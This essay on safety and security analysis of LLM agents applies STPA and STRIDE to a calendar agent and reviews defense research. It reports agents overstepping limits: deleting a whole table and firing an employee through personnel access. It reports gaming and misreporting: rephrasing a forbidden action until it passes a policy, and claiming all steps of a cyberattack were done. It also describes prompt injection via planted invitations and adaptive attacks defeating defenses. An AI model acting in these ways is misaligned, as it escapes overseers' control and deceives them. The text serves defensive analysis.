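|---|---|---|---|---|
| List events | The agent does not list events again after a colleague has changed one (H-3) | The agent retrieves the full details of every event when it needs only their times (H-1) | The agent lists events while the user is still editing them (H-3) | Not applicable |
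| Change event | The agent leaves two important events in conflict (H-3) | *The agent moves or overwrites an event that must stay as it is* (H-3) | The agent moves a meeting before the user has answered (H-3) | Not applicable |
| Send email | *The agent moves a meeting but does not notify a participant* (H-2) | *The agent sends private details to someone with no right to see them* (H-1) | *The agent sends the notice after the participant has left for the original meeting* (H-2) | Not applicable |

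The last column is empty because each tool call is a single action with no duration. An agent that could share its user's screen would need that column, since it might stop sharing too late. Listing events is a borderline case because it is a request for feedback. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing commands with feedback rarely changes the results much, because a later step examines feedback too.

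Leveson and Thomas also claim that the four possibilities are provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command fits one of the columns. The analyst can still miss contexts in which a command is unsafe. "The agent sends an email" becomes an unsafe control action only when the analyst specifies a context in which sending it would cause a hazard, and different analysts may think of different contexts. Leveson and Thomas suggest checking whether each command has parameters that could be excessive, insufficient or misdirected. For example, an email can reveal too much, leave out the new time or go to the wrong person.

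The context has to describe the actual situation, not what the controller believes about it. Causes come later, as they do with hazards, so "the agent emails a title that it has misclassified as harmless" does not belong in the table. Cells should be filled in even where safeguards exist. Requiring the user's approval might stop the agent from moving the wrong event, but not if the user approves without reading.

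### Loss scenarios

In the last step, the analyst explains how each unsafe control action could happen. Leveson and Thomas look for causes in the controller, its control algorithm, its process model, the feedback it receives and the commands from controllers above it. They warn against listing single causes such as "sensor failure", because accidents often require several causes at once and such a list is little better than an FMEA.

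In one scenario for the private email, the user books the medical appointment and agrees to move the meeting with Bob. The listing tool returns the appointment's title without a label showing who may see it. The developer has told the agent to write polite notices, and the model has learned from ordinary office emails that a polite notice gives a reason. The agent therefore tells Bob about the appointment in an email the user never sees.

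Each part of this scenario suggests a different fix. The developer could label private details, withhold titles from the agent when it writes an email, tell it not to give reasons, or show the user the draft. Telling the agent not to give reasons is the easiest fix but also the least dependable, since the model might not follow the instruction.

A hazard can also arise when another part of the system carries out a harmless command badly. The agent might write a suitable notice, but the email tool might attach the full record of the conflict. Reviewing the agent's text would not catch this. Leveson and Thomas extend the step to security by asking how an adversary could interfere with the same commands and feedback. An analyst who asks this would find the planted invitation.

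A scenario for the overwritten event could begin with a 10 AM client call that conflicts with a calendar entry called "Q3 review". That entry is the board meeting, but the calendar has no field for marking an event as fixed. The agent has instructions to resolve every conflict. It asks whether to free up 10 AM for the call, and the user agrees without remembering what else is scheduled. The agent replaces the entry. The tool reports success but does not show what the agent removed, so neither the agent nor the user learns that the board meeting is gone.

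The developer could add a field for fixed events, let the agent leave difficult conflicts to the user, and make the tool return the old entry along with the new one. An analyst could find this scenario even if the user had never mentioned board meetings, because H-3 covers any event the user must attend. The user's help is still valuable, since an outsider might not know that "Q3 review" is important.

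One part of this step, explaining the controller's behavior, is weaker for agents than for conventional machines. When Leveson and Thomas analyze an aircraft's automatic brakes, they can look for the cause of a late command in the controller's processing delays. A developer asking why a language model would mention an appointment can read its instructions, but much of its behavior comes from training. Khlaaf says that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Scenarios about missing labels and feedback are therefore easier to verify than scenarios about what the model will do.

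### Safe systems from unreliable agents

One response is to assume that the agent will make mistakes and design the rest of the system accordingly. In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) borrow this approach from industries that depend on people, where safety engineers treat human error as unavoidable but manageable. These engineers distinguish between a person approach, which attributes an accident to someone's mistake and responds with training or discipline, and a system approach, which changes the conditions that made the mistake likely or harmful. Bellay and colleagues see further model training as the equivalent of the person approach. They support such training but think engineers have paid too little attention to the system around the agent.

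The "dirty dozen", a list of twelve common causes of human error, provides a way to compare agents with people. An agent's equivalent of fatigue is a task that requires more context than it can process, so it loses track of earlier instructions. Distraction occurs when something in the context draws the agent's attention away from a policy. Pressure leads the agent to put speed before accuracy, and norms cause trouble when habits from the training data conflict with workplace rules.

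An analyst can use this list to find loss scenarios that the model's design does not reveal. Starting from fatigue, for example, the analyst might consider a calendar with so many events that the agent loses track of a privacy instruction. Starting from norms, the analyst might consider a polite email that gives a reason. But the comparison is only a source of ideas, and Bellay and colleagues acknowledge that agents differ greatly from people in some ways.

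One difference is that an agent repeatedly reads text it wrote. Bellay and colleagues describe an agent that correctly rejects an action because a policy forbids it, then keeps rephrasing the action until one version gets past the policy. Another problem is what they call a mosaic, a harmful task made up of harmless steps. An agent can also misreport its work. In one of their examples, an agent carries out only the first and last steps of a five-step cyberattack, which succeeds anyway, but reports completing all five.

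Their proposed controls include giving data-heavy subtasks to separate agents so that the main agent's context stays short, and restricting inputs and outputs to a narrow formal language that another program can check. They also suggest that the agent consider the possible consequences of a whole plan before acting and record why each action complies with policy.

Some of these controls would protect better than others. A program that checks a restricted language works even when the model makes a mistake. An agent that reviews its own plan may repeat the mistake in the review, and one that misreports its work may also record a false justification. Bellay and colleagues did not test any of the controls in their short position paper. Their argument for designing around mistakes does not depend on how often they happen, since even a rare mistake can be serious if nothing outside the model stops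 it.

### From requirements to rules a program can enforce

Doshi and colleagues developed this approach in more detail for the calendar agent. Their shortened STPA goes from stakeholders to values, losses and harmful system behavior, and then to requirements for the losses worth addressing. It leaves out the control structure and the table of unsafe control actions.

It produces two requirements. Notification emails must contain only essential event details and no private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user explicitly authorizes it. The agent must also promptly notify all other attendees whenever it changes an event.

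A program cannot reliably check whether a reason is "personal", so Doshi and colleagues turn the requirements into rules about data and tool calls. The data-flow rule bars people who are not attending an event from seeing any of its details. Information derived from those details is at least as restricted, and an email must exclude anything its recipient is not allowed to see. The ordering rule requires the agent to send one email to every attendee directly after each change to an event.

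The data-flow rule would prevent the medical leak without any need to judge whether the appointment's title is medical. Bob is not attending the appointment, so the title must be kept from him, whether it mentions a clinic or a haircut. The rule needs only the list of attendees and a record of where each piece of information came from.

That record is difficult to keep because the listing tool puts every event into the same context, and any later email might draw on any of them. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a cautious developer could forbid emails once the agent has listed events. But the agent has to look at the calendar to find a conflict, and the ordering rule then requires it to send notices, so it could not obey both rules if the ban lasted for the whole task. A more flexible option in the paper is to hide unrelated events from the agent before it writes an email.

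The paper describes four tiers of enforcement. A blocklist stops forbidden actions, such as sending private data by email. A mustlist requires certain actions, such as notifying each attendee after a change. An allowlist lets safe actions, such as the first notice to each attendee, proceed without the user's approval. The last tier, confirmation, requires the user's approval in ambiguous or high-stakes cases, such as an email that would include private information. The aim is to spare users constant requests for approval.

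Doshi and colleagues want a separate program to check every tool call before it runs, so that the agent cannot bypass the rules. The program would need labels on the data and the tools, so they propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, to require labels for what each tool can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. If a label is "unsure", the program asks the user. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but would need vetted suppliers or some form of certification for tools from an open market.

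To test the idea, they built a formal model in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. The model represents tools, messages, labels and the steps an agent can take. It also defines hazards, such as private data reaching a tool not authorized to receive it. Alloy's analyzer then searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length for one that leads to a hazard. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an external email. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants.

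This result shows that the rules are consistent with useful work in the model, but not how a real agent would perform. The search covers only sequences up to the chosen length, and the guarantee depends on correct labels. If the calendar wrongly lists Bob as an attendee of the medical appointment, the rules will let the agent tell him about it. At the time of writing, the paper's authors had not built the program that would intercept tool calls. They planned to build it and measure how many risky interactions the method covers and how often it interrupts users.

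The two rules also don't cover a risk that Doshi and colleagues mention, that the agent might overwrite an important event. An agent that replaced the board meeting and promptly informed every attendee would satisfy both rules. The confirmation tier could prevent this if someone labeled the meeting as high-stakes. The full table of unsafe control actions prompts an analyst to consider such overwriting when examining the tool that changes events.

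### Threats as a type of hazard

Khlaaf gives a more general reason for beginning with safety. Safety engineers try to prevent a system from harming its surroundings, whereas security engineers try to protect the system from surroundings that are often hostile. Khlaaf therefore considers safety frameworks more suitable than threat modeling for finding harms that a system does to its surroundings. The medical leak is a harm of this kind, since the agent harms its user.

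She adds that a system can do harm while fulfilling its purpose, so engineers need safety requirements as well as functional ones. A self-driving car has a functional requirement to get into the correct lane before a turn, and a safety requirement that limits how sharply it may force other road users to brake or swerve. The calendar agent has to resolve conflicts, but that requirement alone does not specify which meetings it must leave in place or what it must not disclose.

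Khlaaf argues that a threat can count as a type of hazard and that safety frameworks "can often subsume threat models". She would keep threat modeling within a broader safety assessment, because an attacker who manipulates a model can also make it harm people.

The word "often" matters because a safety analysis can absorb a threat only if its losses and hazards are broad enough to include it. The STRIDE table in the previous section included maintenance staff who read users' appointments in the log. The STPA illustration does not cover this threat, because H-1 refers only to outgoing emails. An analyst could widen the hazard to include any disclosure of private details, but would first have to notice the gap. An analyst using STRIDE would check the log because it is in the diagram and information disclosure is on the checklist.

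Khlaaf's argument also supports safety engineering in general more than STPA in particular. She considers STPA necessary for analyzing how interactions between subsystems produce unexpected behavior, but she builds her own proposal on a US military standard, MIL-STD-882E, which combines the severity of a hazard with its probability. For example, she rates a language model's production of biased text as critical in severity, with a likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten.

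The first limitation she acknowledges concerns such estimates. In conventional safety engineering, a team decides how much risk is tolerable and designs safeguards to meet that target. Khlaaf says this is difficult for AI because models fail in new and unpredictable ways, and nobody can yet quantify those failures as engineers do for industrial control systems. STPA does not require probabilities, so an analyst can identify the medical leak without estimating how often it will happen. The developer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to, but this only helps the developer decide what to fix first.

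The second limitation is verification. Engineers gain confidence in ordinary software through static analysis (examining the code without running it), formal proof and extensive testing, but according to Khlaaf, many of these techniques do not carry over to machine-learning models. Doshi and colleagues partly avoid the problem by checking the rules around the model but not the model itself. This works for hazards they can express as rules about data and tool calls, but it does not help with an email that contains only permitted details and still misleads Bob about why the meeting moved.

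Khlaaf's own remedy is to restrict what engineers have to assess by defining an operational design domain, a term from self-driving vehicles for the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets, and a general AI model likewise needs a separate assessment for each use. Doshi and colleagues similarly restrict their method to agents with a specific task, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that can do anything. An analyst can ask a calendar agent's users which outcomes they could not accept, but with a general-purpose assistant, the analyst would first have to decide which uses to consider.

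## The case for one analysis that covers both

A planted invitation and a genuine scheduling conflict can both end with the agent emailing private details to the wrong person. If separate teams study the two cases, one team's fix can cause a problem the other is trying to prevent. Suppose the security team follows a countermeasure in the STRIDE table and has the listing tool leave out any text that outsiders wrote. This keeps the planted instruction from reaching the model, but it also hides a client's note in an invitation's description, such as "can we start at 4 instead?", so the client and the user turn up at different times. The security team has no reason to consult the list of STPA hazards, which includes a participant having the wrong time for a meeting. An analyst working from that list would have a good chance of noticing the problem.

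### One safeguard, two assumptions

Qi and colleagues argue that anyone managing AI risk needs to consider two cases, one in which an adversary is trying to make the system fail and one in which nobody is. A safeguard can do well in one and badly in the other. For example, training language models to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm but does much less against jailbreaks, which are inputs that people write to get around the training. Qi's group would have evaluators judge the training separately in each case, rather than treat jailbreaks as proof that it is useless, as critics sometimes do.

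The distinction between safety and security also helps clarify a dispute about how much jailbreaks matter. Some people point out that a jailbroken model's instructions for building a bomb are too naive to be dangerous. They may be right about safety, because little harm follows, but the guardrail's failure is still a security problem, and the same failure in a more capable model could do more damage.

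A team that thinks only about attackers can make the opposite mistake and reject a simple safeguard because a determined adversary could bypass it. For example, the calendar agent could be instructed not to give reasons for a change. Text from an outsider might override that instruction, but when there is no attack it would probably keep some medical appointments out of emails.

Organizations do neglect one side. Qi and colleagues searched the technical report for one large language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of attacks on the model. A keyword count is crude evidence, and their example from medicine is better. Makers of medical devices in the United States already had to follow a risk management framework for safety, yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress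 passed legislation on the subject in 2022.

The paper supports an analysis that covers both kinds of cause, but it does not say whether the same people should do all of it with the same technique. It recommends that risk managers state both objectives explicitly, and warns that people who blur the two may neglect one.

### Security-informed safety

Engineers who work on railways and power plants faced this question before anyone built AI agents. Their slogan is "If it's not secure, it's not safe". In *Security Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield, who work at a consultancy called Adelard that writes and reviews safety cases, apply this idea to those documents. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, and they found that a significant portion of it has to change once its writers account for attackers.

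Some of the changes concern time, because attackers improve while worn parts keep failing in much the same way. A security control that was adequate at installation may therefore be too weak a few years later. Other changes concern the supply chain, since an attacker may tamper with a part before it arrives.

A safety feature can also help an attacker. Many industrial systems stop when something goes wrong, which is sensible if faults are rare and accidental. Netkachova and Bloomfield point out that this makes denial-of-service attacks relatively easy, because the attacker only has to trigger the stop. A calendar agent that shut down after every suspicious invitation would have the same weakness, since anyone could keep it switched off by sending such invitations.

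Adelard's engineers adapt Hazop (hazard and operability study), a safety method in which a team goes through a design and uses a list of guidewords to ask how each part could deviate from what the designers intended. They add security guidewords and bring in people from more disciplines. Their commercial reason is that clients don't want to pay twice for assurance or discover late in a project that the safety and security requirements conflict. The article draws on the firm's own practice and doesn't measure how much money or rework the combined method saves.

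### How STPA-Sec brings in deliberate causes

STPA has a security version called STPA-Sec. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, designed it for a team of security, operations and domain experts. The team first looks for vulnerable states the system could enter and for whatever in its structure allows it to enter them, then considers the threats that could exploit those states.

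A second article, *An integrated approach to safety and security based on systems theory* (Young and Leveson, 2014), gives the reasoning. Security teams tend to begin with tactics, such as how to keep intruders out of a network. To do this well, they have to predict who will attack, with what skills and for what purpose, but they know little about any of these. They know much more about their own system, so the article recommends starting with the services that must keep working and the losses that would be unacceptable. That list is short, and a control that keeps the system out of a vulnerable state also works against attackers the team did not anticipate, including insiders.

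Covering security as well as safety hardly changes the STPA procedure. The first three steps stay the same, and deliberate causes enter only in the last, when the team writes loss scenarios. Young and Leveson use Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges, to show why this can work. The automated controller had incorrect data showing the centrifuges spinning more slowly than they were, and it commanded them to speed up when they were already at maximum speed. A broken sensor could have produced the same incorrect data. In both cases the unsafe control action is "increases speed when the centrifuges are at maximum speed", and an analyst can write it down before knowing about either cause.

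Leveson and Thomas specify where the analyst should consider an adversary. An adversary might have corrupted the way the controller makes decisions, or could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or read the feedback the controller receives and the commands it sends. In their aircraft example, the automatic brakes stay off after landing because the controller never receives a signal that the wheels have touched down. The cause might be wheels sliding on a wet runway or a failed sensor. Including security adds two more possible causes: an adversary who fakes a low wheel speed and one who cuts the sensor's power.

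These questions cover much of STRIDE, but they do not mention repudiation or elevation of privilege. They also do not broaden a hazard such as H-1, which omits the maintenance staff who read the log. A security expert on the team is the person most likely to notice this kind of gap.

Other researchers have tried different ways of joining the fields. *SAFE and Secure* presents a hazard analysis that combines a model of the adversary with the categories that safety engineers use for faults and errors. It separates an error's immediate effect on a component from its cause, so the analyst can work out what a corrupted message does before asking whether a person or a fault corrupted it. Leveson (2020) goes further by proposing a single definition that covers safety and security. She wants security engineers to look beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out.

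### One email with two causes

The calendar agent provides an example of the last step. In one unsafe control action from the earlier STPA table, the agent sends private details to someone with no right to see them. The illustrative table below compares the medical leak with an attack in which an outsider sends an invitation containing instructions for the agent to email the week's appointments to the outsider.

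| Part of the control loop | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from the listing tool | The appointment's title arrives without a label showing who may see it | The invitation's description arrives without a label showing that an outsider wrote it |
| Process model | Nothing in the context tells the model that the appointment is private | Nothing in the context tells the model that the instruction did not come from the user |
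| Control algorithm | The model has learned that polite notices give reasons, so it mentions the appointment | The model has learned to follow instructions, so it lists the appointments |
| Feedback to the user | The user does not see the email before it goes out | The user does not see the email before it goes out |
| Email tool | The tool sends any text to any address | The tool sends any text to any address |

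The last two rows are identical, so a fix there works whatever the cause. The developer could show the user each draft, or have a program check each email before the tool sends it. The first two rows need different labels, one for confidentiality and one for trust. An analyst who considered only the accident would probably ask for the confidentiality label but not the trust label.

Doshi and colleagues propose a data-flow rule that withholds an event's details from non-attendees. This rule belongs in the bottom row because it would stop both emails without anyone deciding whether an attacker was involved. They complain that most research on controlling information flow in agents deals narrowly with prompt injection. The same controls could also prevent accidents if developers wrote rules with accidents in mind.

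### A hazard list with malicious users on it

In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, MITRE researchers Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) built a mixed list for a real class of systems. They applied STPA in work for a US Department of Defense office that oversees testing. A RAG-LLM system is a language model that retrieves documents and uses them to answer a question. A person reads the answer and decides what to do, so the system is not an agent in the sense used here. The paper's example is a fictional system that helps analysts follow a company's competitors.

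The hazards were reduced to six scenarios. AI specialists rate how likely each scenario is on technical grounds, and users rate how badly it would affect their work.

| Scenario | Technical risk | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious user gets the system to produce malicious content | High | Moderate |
| A user puts the system to an unauthorized use | Low | Moderate |
| The system produces unacceptable content in response to a benign prompt | Low | Low |
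| Nobody notices that an answer is of unacceptable quality | High | High |
| The user cannot correct a bad answer | Low | High |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate |

A manager can compare attacks and accidents when they are rated on one scale. Here the top priority is the bad answer that nobody notices. It involves no attacker, so a security team working alone might never have listed it. The ratings are for an invented system, though, so they illustrate the format but don't establish which dangers are worst in general.

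The list also has no scenario in which an outsider plants instructions in a document that the system later retrieves. Its only attackers are users. The planted document could fit under unacceptable content in response to a benign prompt, since the user would have asked an innocent question. But the discussion questions for that scenario are about sensitive topics, bias and what someone could infer from the system's data. A team that followed them could easily miss the equivalent of the planted invitation, even though the list includes malicious users.

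### When two rare faults stop being rare

The hardest question for a combined analysis is whether methods developed from studying accidents can handle an attacker who adapts. Safety engineers often rely on layers of protection, assuming that two layers will rarely fail together. The calendar agent illustrates how such an attacker can undermine that assumption.

Suppose the developer has adopted the data-flow rule. Telling Bob about the medical appointment now takes two faults. The calendar has to list him wrongly as an attendee, and the agent has to put the appointment's details in an email to him. If each fault affects one notice in a thousand, and the two are independent, they coincide in

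1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of all notices. A company whose agents send 10,000 notices a day would expect such a leak about once every hundred days.

The multiplication is valid only if the faults are independent. Suppose the tool for changing events can also change who attends them. An outsider's invitation could tell the agent to add the outsider to the appointment and then send out a notice about it. An attacker who can trigger both faults can make them coincide, so the one-in-a-million figure no longer applies. The risk then depends on how often the model follows the instruction. If it does so only once in a hundred attempts, each attempt is still 10,000 times more likely to cause a leak than an ordinary notice is. The outsider can also keep trying. After 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An outsider who learned from each failure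 would probably need fewer attempts.

Netkachova and Bloomfield expect security threats to undermine the independence of safety barriers in this way. They describe an attack on power companies in Ukraine on 23 December 2015, which cut off 80,000 customers. It combined malware, direct action by the intruders and a denial-of-service attack on the phone systems. A blackout and jammed phone lines would seldom happen together by chance, but the attackers caused both.

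To state the difference mathematically, let L(d, s) be the loss that design d suffers in situation s. According to Qi and colleagues, people who work on accidents usually look for the design that minimizes the average of L over a fixed distribution of situations, while people who work on security look for the one that minimizes the maximum of L over everything an adversary could do. The double fault adds a millionth of its loss to the average, but its full loss counts toward the maximum if an adversary can cause it.

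### What STPA's worst case leaves out

STPA avoids part of this problem because it does not multiply probabilities. Leveson and Thomas keep unsafe control actions in the table regardless of safeguards, so an analyst can't remove the private email from it on the grounds that a filter will catch it or that two faults will rarely coincide. Under the worst-case assumption, an email of this kind is dangerous however unlikely it seems.

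STPA does not establish whether a particular filter will stop the email. The worst case in its definition of a hazard refers to conditions around the system, such as a colleague who opens the email and forwards it to the whole office. To find out whether a filter holds, someone has to search through the many things an attacker could write. An analyst can record "an adversary evades the filter" as a loss scenario and recommend a second filter without knowing that the same text would get past both.

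In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran this kind of search on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two of the prompt injection defenses, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants also broke both defenses, with 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

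These figures do not predict how often an ordinary outsider would get past a filter. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could hold at all, not how much effort it took to break. They also tested each defense alone, whereas a careful developer would use several. But their results show that a failure rate such as 1%, measured on a fixed set of attacks, should not go into a calculation like the one above. The results also count against one test method in the MITRE study. Charnetzki and Pomales say that testers can use standard prompts to check the guardrails against malicious users, and standard prompts are a fixed set.

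Defenses outside the model may last longer. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. The one defense that held was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user received it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The test used one automated attacker, so a better one might still get through. Still, the result agrees with Doshi and colleagues' argument for fixed rules. A second model that screens for attacks makes each attempt less likely to work, but a persistent attacker may need only one success.

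Hazard analysis and adversarial testing therefore do different jobs here. A developer can use STPA to identify which emails must never go out and to see that the email tool is a good place to stop them. Someone then has to test that check by attacking it, including the attendee list it depends on. In the example, that test would lead the developer to require the user's approval before the agent adds anyone to an event, or to apply the rule to the list as it stood before the agent started work.

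### Objections to merging

People who want safety and security engineers to cooperate still disagree about how far to go. *A unified versus integrated approach*, from a Packt book for practitioners, takes it as self-evident that disconnected efforts are inefficient and lead to rework, but describes the choice of a unified approach as much less obvious. In a unified approach, the two fields share methods and documents, so that a failure analysis, for example, also lists malicious causes.

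Merging the two analyses may dilute expertise. Qi and colleagues note that safety work often requires an understanding of how a system affects society, while security work requires practice in thinking like an adversary. Few people are good at both. An STPA specialist who reaches the question about adversaries may write "attacker tampers with feedback" and move on, which gives the developer almost nothing to build or test. Young and Leveson address this by putting security experts on the team, as Adelard does in its Hazop studies. The team could also use attack catalogs such as ATLAS or OWASP's lists to answer the question about adversaries in detail. Threat modeling is then part of the combined analysis, and a company that dropped it to save money would lose most of the benefit.

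Length is also a problem. The STPA table for the calendar agent has nine unsafe control actions, and Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might issue one. That makes 36 questions, and asking each again with an attacker in mind would double the number. Charnetzki and Pomales found that long lists of hazards quickly overwhelm the managers and users who have to set priorities, and that even experts need a lot of time to produce a list from a blank page. Their remedy was a reusable model and six broad scenarios, but these left out the attack on retrieved documents, which suggests that such a short list can miss attacks.

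Two separate analyses would be even longer than a combined one. Each would need a diagram of the same agent and an account of what it must not do, and someone would have to reconcile the results. In STPA-Sec, the team does the first three steps once. Many causes also have the same fix, as in the last two rows of the email table, so the developers' task list should grow more slowly than the list of scenarios. This is plausible for an agent with three tools, but for a large system it depends on how many attacks need their own defense.

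The hardest objection to answer comes from how companies divide responsibility. The security team and the product team may have separate budgets and standards, and may be unable to share everything they write. Qi and colleagues describe a similar difficulty between governments. The United States often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques than nuclear security techniques, because sharing security techniques could expose weaknesses in its own systems. A combined analysis of the calendar agent would contain working instructions for stealing a user's appointments, so a company would want to restrict who reads it. The designers who most need to know about the medical leak might then never see the analysis.

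Legal liability is another reason to distinguish attacks from accidents. An attacker's intent can matter after a loss, even if, as Young and Leveson suggest, it may not matter when the controls prevent the loss in any case. According to Qi and colleagues, a company in the United States that built no guardrails could be liable for the harm its model does, whereas a company that followed best practice might escape liability if users deliberately bypassed its guardrails.

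A company can address most of these concerns without going back to two unconnected analyses. The teams can share the losses, hazards and control structure, which reveal little to an attacker, and keep the detailed attack scenarios in a restricted annex that the security team owns. They can label the cause of each scenario as accidental or deliberate. Both teams should approve any change to a shared control. If the product team had reviewed the plan to hide outsiders' text from the agent, it could have asked what would happen to the client who wanted to start at 4.

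## Whether attacker-first analysis finds errors that nobody intended

Of the unintended errors described so far, a threat modeler is most likely to find the medical leak. It is a case of information disclosure, one of STRIDE's categories, but an analyst will recognize it only by asking whether an authorized flow could carry the wrong details or go to the wrong person, and no step of STRIDE requires that question.

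Other errors fit the checklist less well. The illustrative table below pairs four of them with the closest STRIDE question.

| Error | Closest STRIDE question | What the question leads to |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tells colleagues about a medical appointment | Information disclosure: who could see the email? | A limit on what emails contain, if the analyst considers authorized recipients |
| The agent confuses day and month and books a flight for the wrong date | Tampering: who could change the date? | Protection for the date on its way to the agent, which then misreads it |
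| The agent moves a meeting and does not notify a participant | Denial of service: who could block the notice? | A more reliable email service, which has no notice to deliver |
| The agent keeps retrying a tool call that always fails | Denial of service: who could exhaust the agent's resources? | A cap on the number of calls, which also stops the accidental loop |

STRIDE works best on errors whose results an attacker might also want. An outsider could profit from reading someone's appointments or enjoy running up a company's bill, so the first and last rows lead to useful fixes. Few attackers would want to book a stranger's flight for the wrong day. In the third row, the agent does nothing, so an attacker has no action to abuse. The STPA table for the calendar agent lists the missing notice in its column for commands the agent fails to give. An analyst who followed Leveson and Thomas's advice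 to check each command's parameters would find the wrong-date error.

### How small errors add up

One mistake in a hundred may seem tolerable, but agents take many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that an agent completes 100 steps without an error is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. For ten steps it is still about 90%. To get through 100 steps without an error 99% of the time, the agent would have to succeed at each step about 99.99% of the time.

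Real steps are rarely independent, so the 37% can be wrong in either direction. Errors may cluster in a few difficult tasks. Suppose one task in a hundred uses a date format that makes the agent fail at every step, and the other 99 cause no trouble. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but 99% of the tasks finish without an error. Steps can also get harder as a task goes on, for example when the agent loses track of earlier instructions. If the developer measured the 99% on short tasks, long tasks will then fail more often than the formula predicts.

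The 37% is also the chance of making no error at all, not the chance of a good result. A later step may catch a mistake, or it may make the mistake worse without adding another error. In the earlier flight example, the booking agent makes the only mistake, by entering the wrong date, and the calendar agent then rearranges the meetings on that date just as its developer intended. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on where autonomous systems need human judgment, describes how an unchecked error can pass from one agent's output into the next agent's input, and how accidents can arise among controllers that all work as designed.

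One remedy, proposed in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), is to have several agents do each step and take a vote. If three agents each make a mistake 1% of the time, independently, then at least two of them are wrong on the same step about 0.03% of the time. The chance of 100 correct steps rises from 37% to about 97%. However, three copies of one model will probably misread an ambiguous date in the same way, so the vote won't catch the mistake.

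*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes case studies in which groups of agents estimated probabilities. In one case, the agents criticized each other's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared. In another, they worked in sequence, and the later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the previous section's double-fault calculation, independence failed because an attacker could cause both faults, but in these cases the agents' shared habits were enough to make it fail without an attacker.

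### What Google wrote about accidents

In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Google security engineers Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) define rogue actions as unintended, harmful or policy-violating behavior by an agent, and say that these can occur without malicious input. For example, an agent asked to "email Mike about the project update" might pick the wrong contact and share sensitive information with him. An agent might also misunderstand the buttons on a complex website and buy something by accident. They add that each round of planning is another chance for flawed logic or hijacking, and that the problems can compound.

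The pages on rogue actions give accidents at least as much space as attacks, with one paragraph on prompt injection and two on misinterpretation. Díaz and colleagues define sensitive data disclosure as an agent improperly revealing private information, which would cover both the email to the wrong Mike and the medical leak. But they explain only how attackers cause it, for instance by getting the agent to put secrets in the URL of a web page it visits.

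Their controls also vary in how much they help with accidents. The first layer is a policy engine, a program outside the model that checks each action before it happens. It might block purchases over $500 and ask the user about those between $100 and $500, which limits the damage whether an attacker or a confusing website caused the purchase. Another sample rule requires the user's approval before the agent sends external email just after processing data from a known suspicious source. That rule would not stop the email to the wrong Mike, because no suspicious source was involved.

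The second layer uses AI models to judge risks that fixed rules miss. Two of its three techniques target attacks. One trains the agent's model on examples of attacks, and the other uses smaller models to look for signs of them. The third technique predicts whether a plan will have an undesirable outcome, so it could also catch accidents.

The agent could most directly prevent the mistake about Mike by asking which Mike the user means. Díaz and colleagues include this among their questions for developers, but don't develop it into a control. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, an online questionnaire, has a similar gap. It says that rogue actions can be accidental or malicious, and one question covers guardrails against both. But the question about testing covers only how the agent handles prompt injection, so a team could answer yes without testing the agent on an address book with two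 Mikes.

### Microsoft's first list

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find their weaknesses, took a broader approach in April 2025. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes the team's work on current and future agents as a failure mode and effects analysis, an older safety method that starts from failing parts. The team used the method loosely. It interviewed developers outside Microsoft, tried to make existing systems fail, reviewed code and threat models, and consulted specialists in security and responsible AI.

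They arrived at 27 failure modes, 11 under safety and 16 under security. None of the sample scenarios for the safety modes needs an attacker. Two of these scenarios involve deleted data. In one, a user discussing a single record tells an agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. In the other, an agent that adds entries to a database notices that storage is running out and deletes all the existing entries to make room.

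In another safety scenario, an agent schedules meetings for colleagues around the world. Nobody has told it how to balance their needs, so it favors people in the United States and gives the others worse working hours. An analyst using STRIDE would probably miss this problem, since nobody reads or changes anything without permission. An analyst using STPA would find it only after asking employees in other countries what they value.

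Even among the 16 security modes, two have scenarios in which nobody abuses the system. Bryan and colleagues define a security failure as a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, whether or not anyone intends it. Under "excessive agency", a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent uses its access to the personnel system to fire him. Under "loss of data provenance", agents pass classified data to one another without the labels that mark it as classified, so a check at the end fails to remove the data. In total, 13 of the 27 modes have a scenario in which nobody abuses the system.

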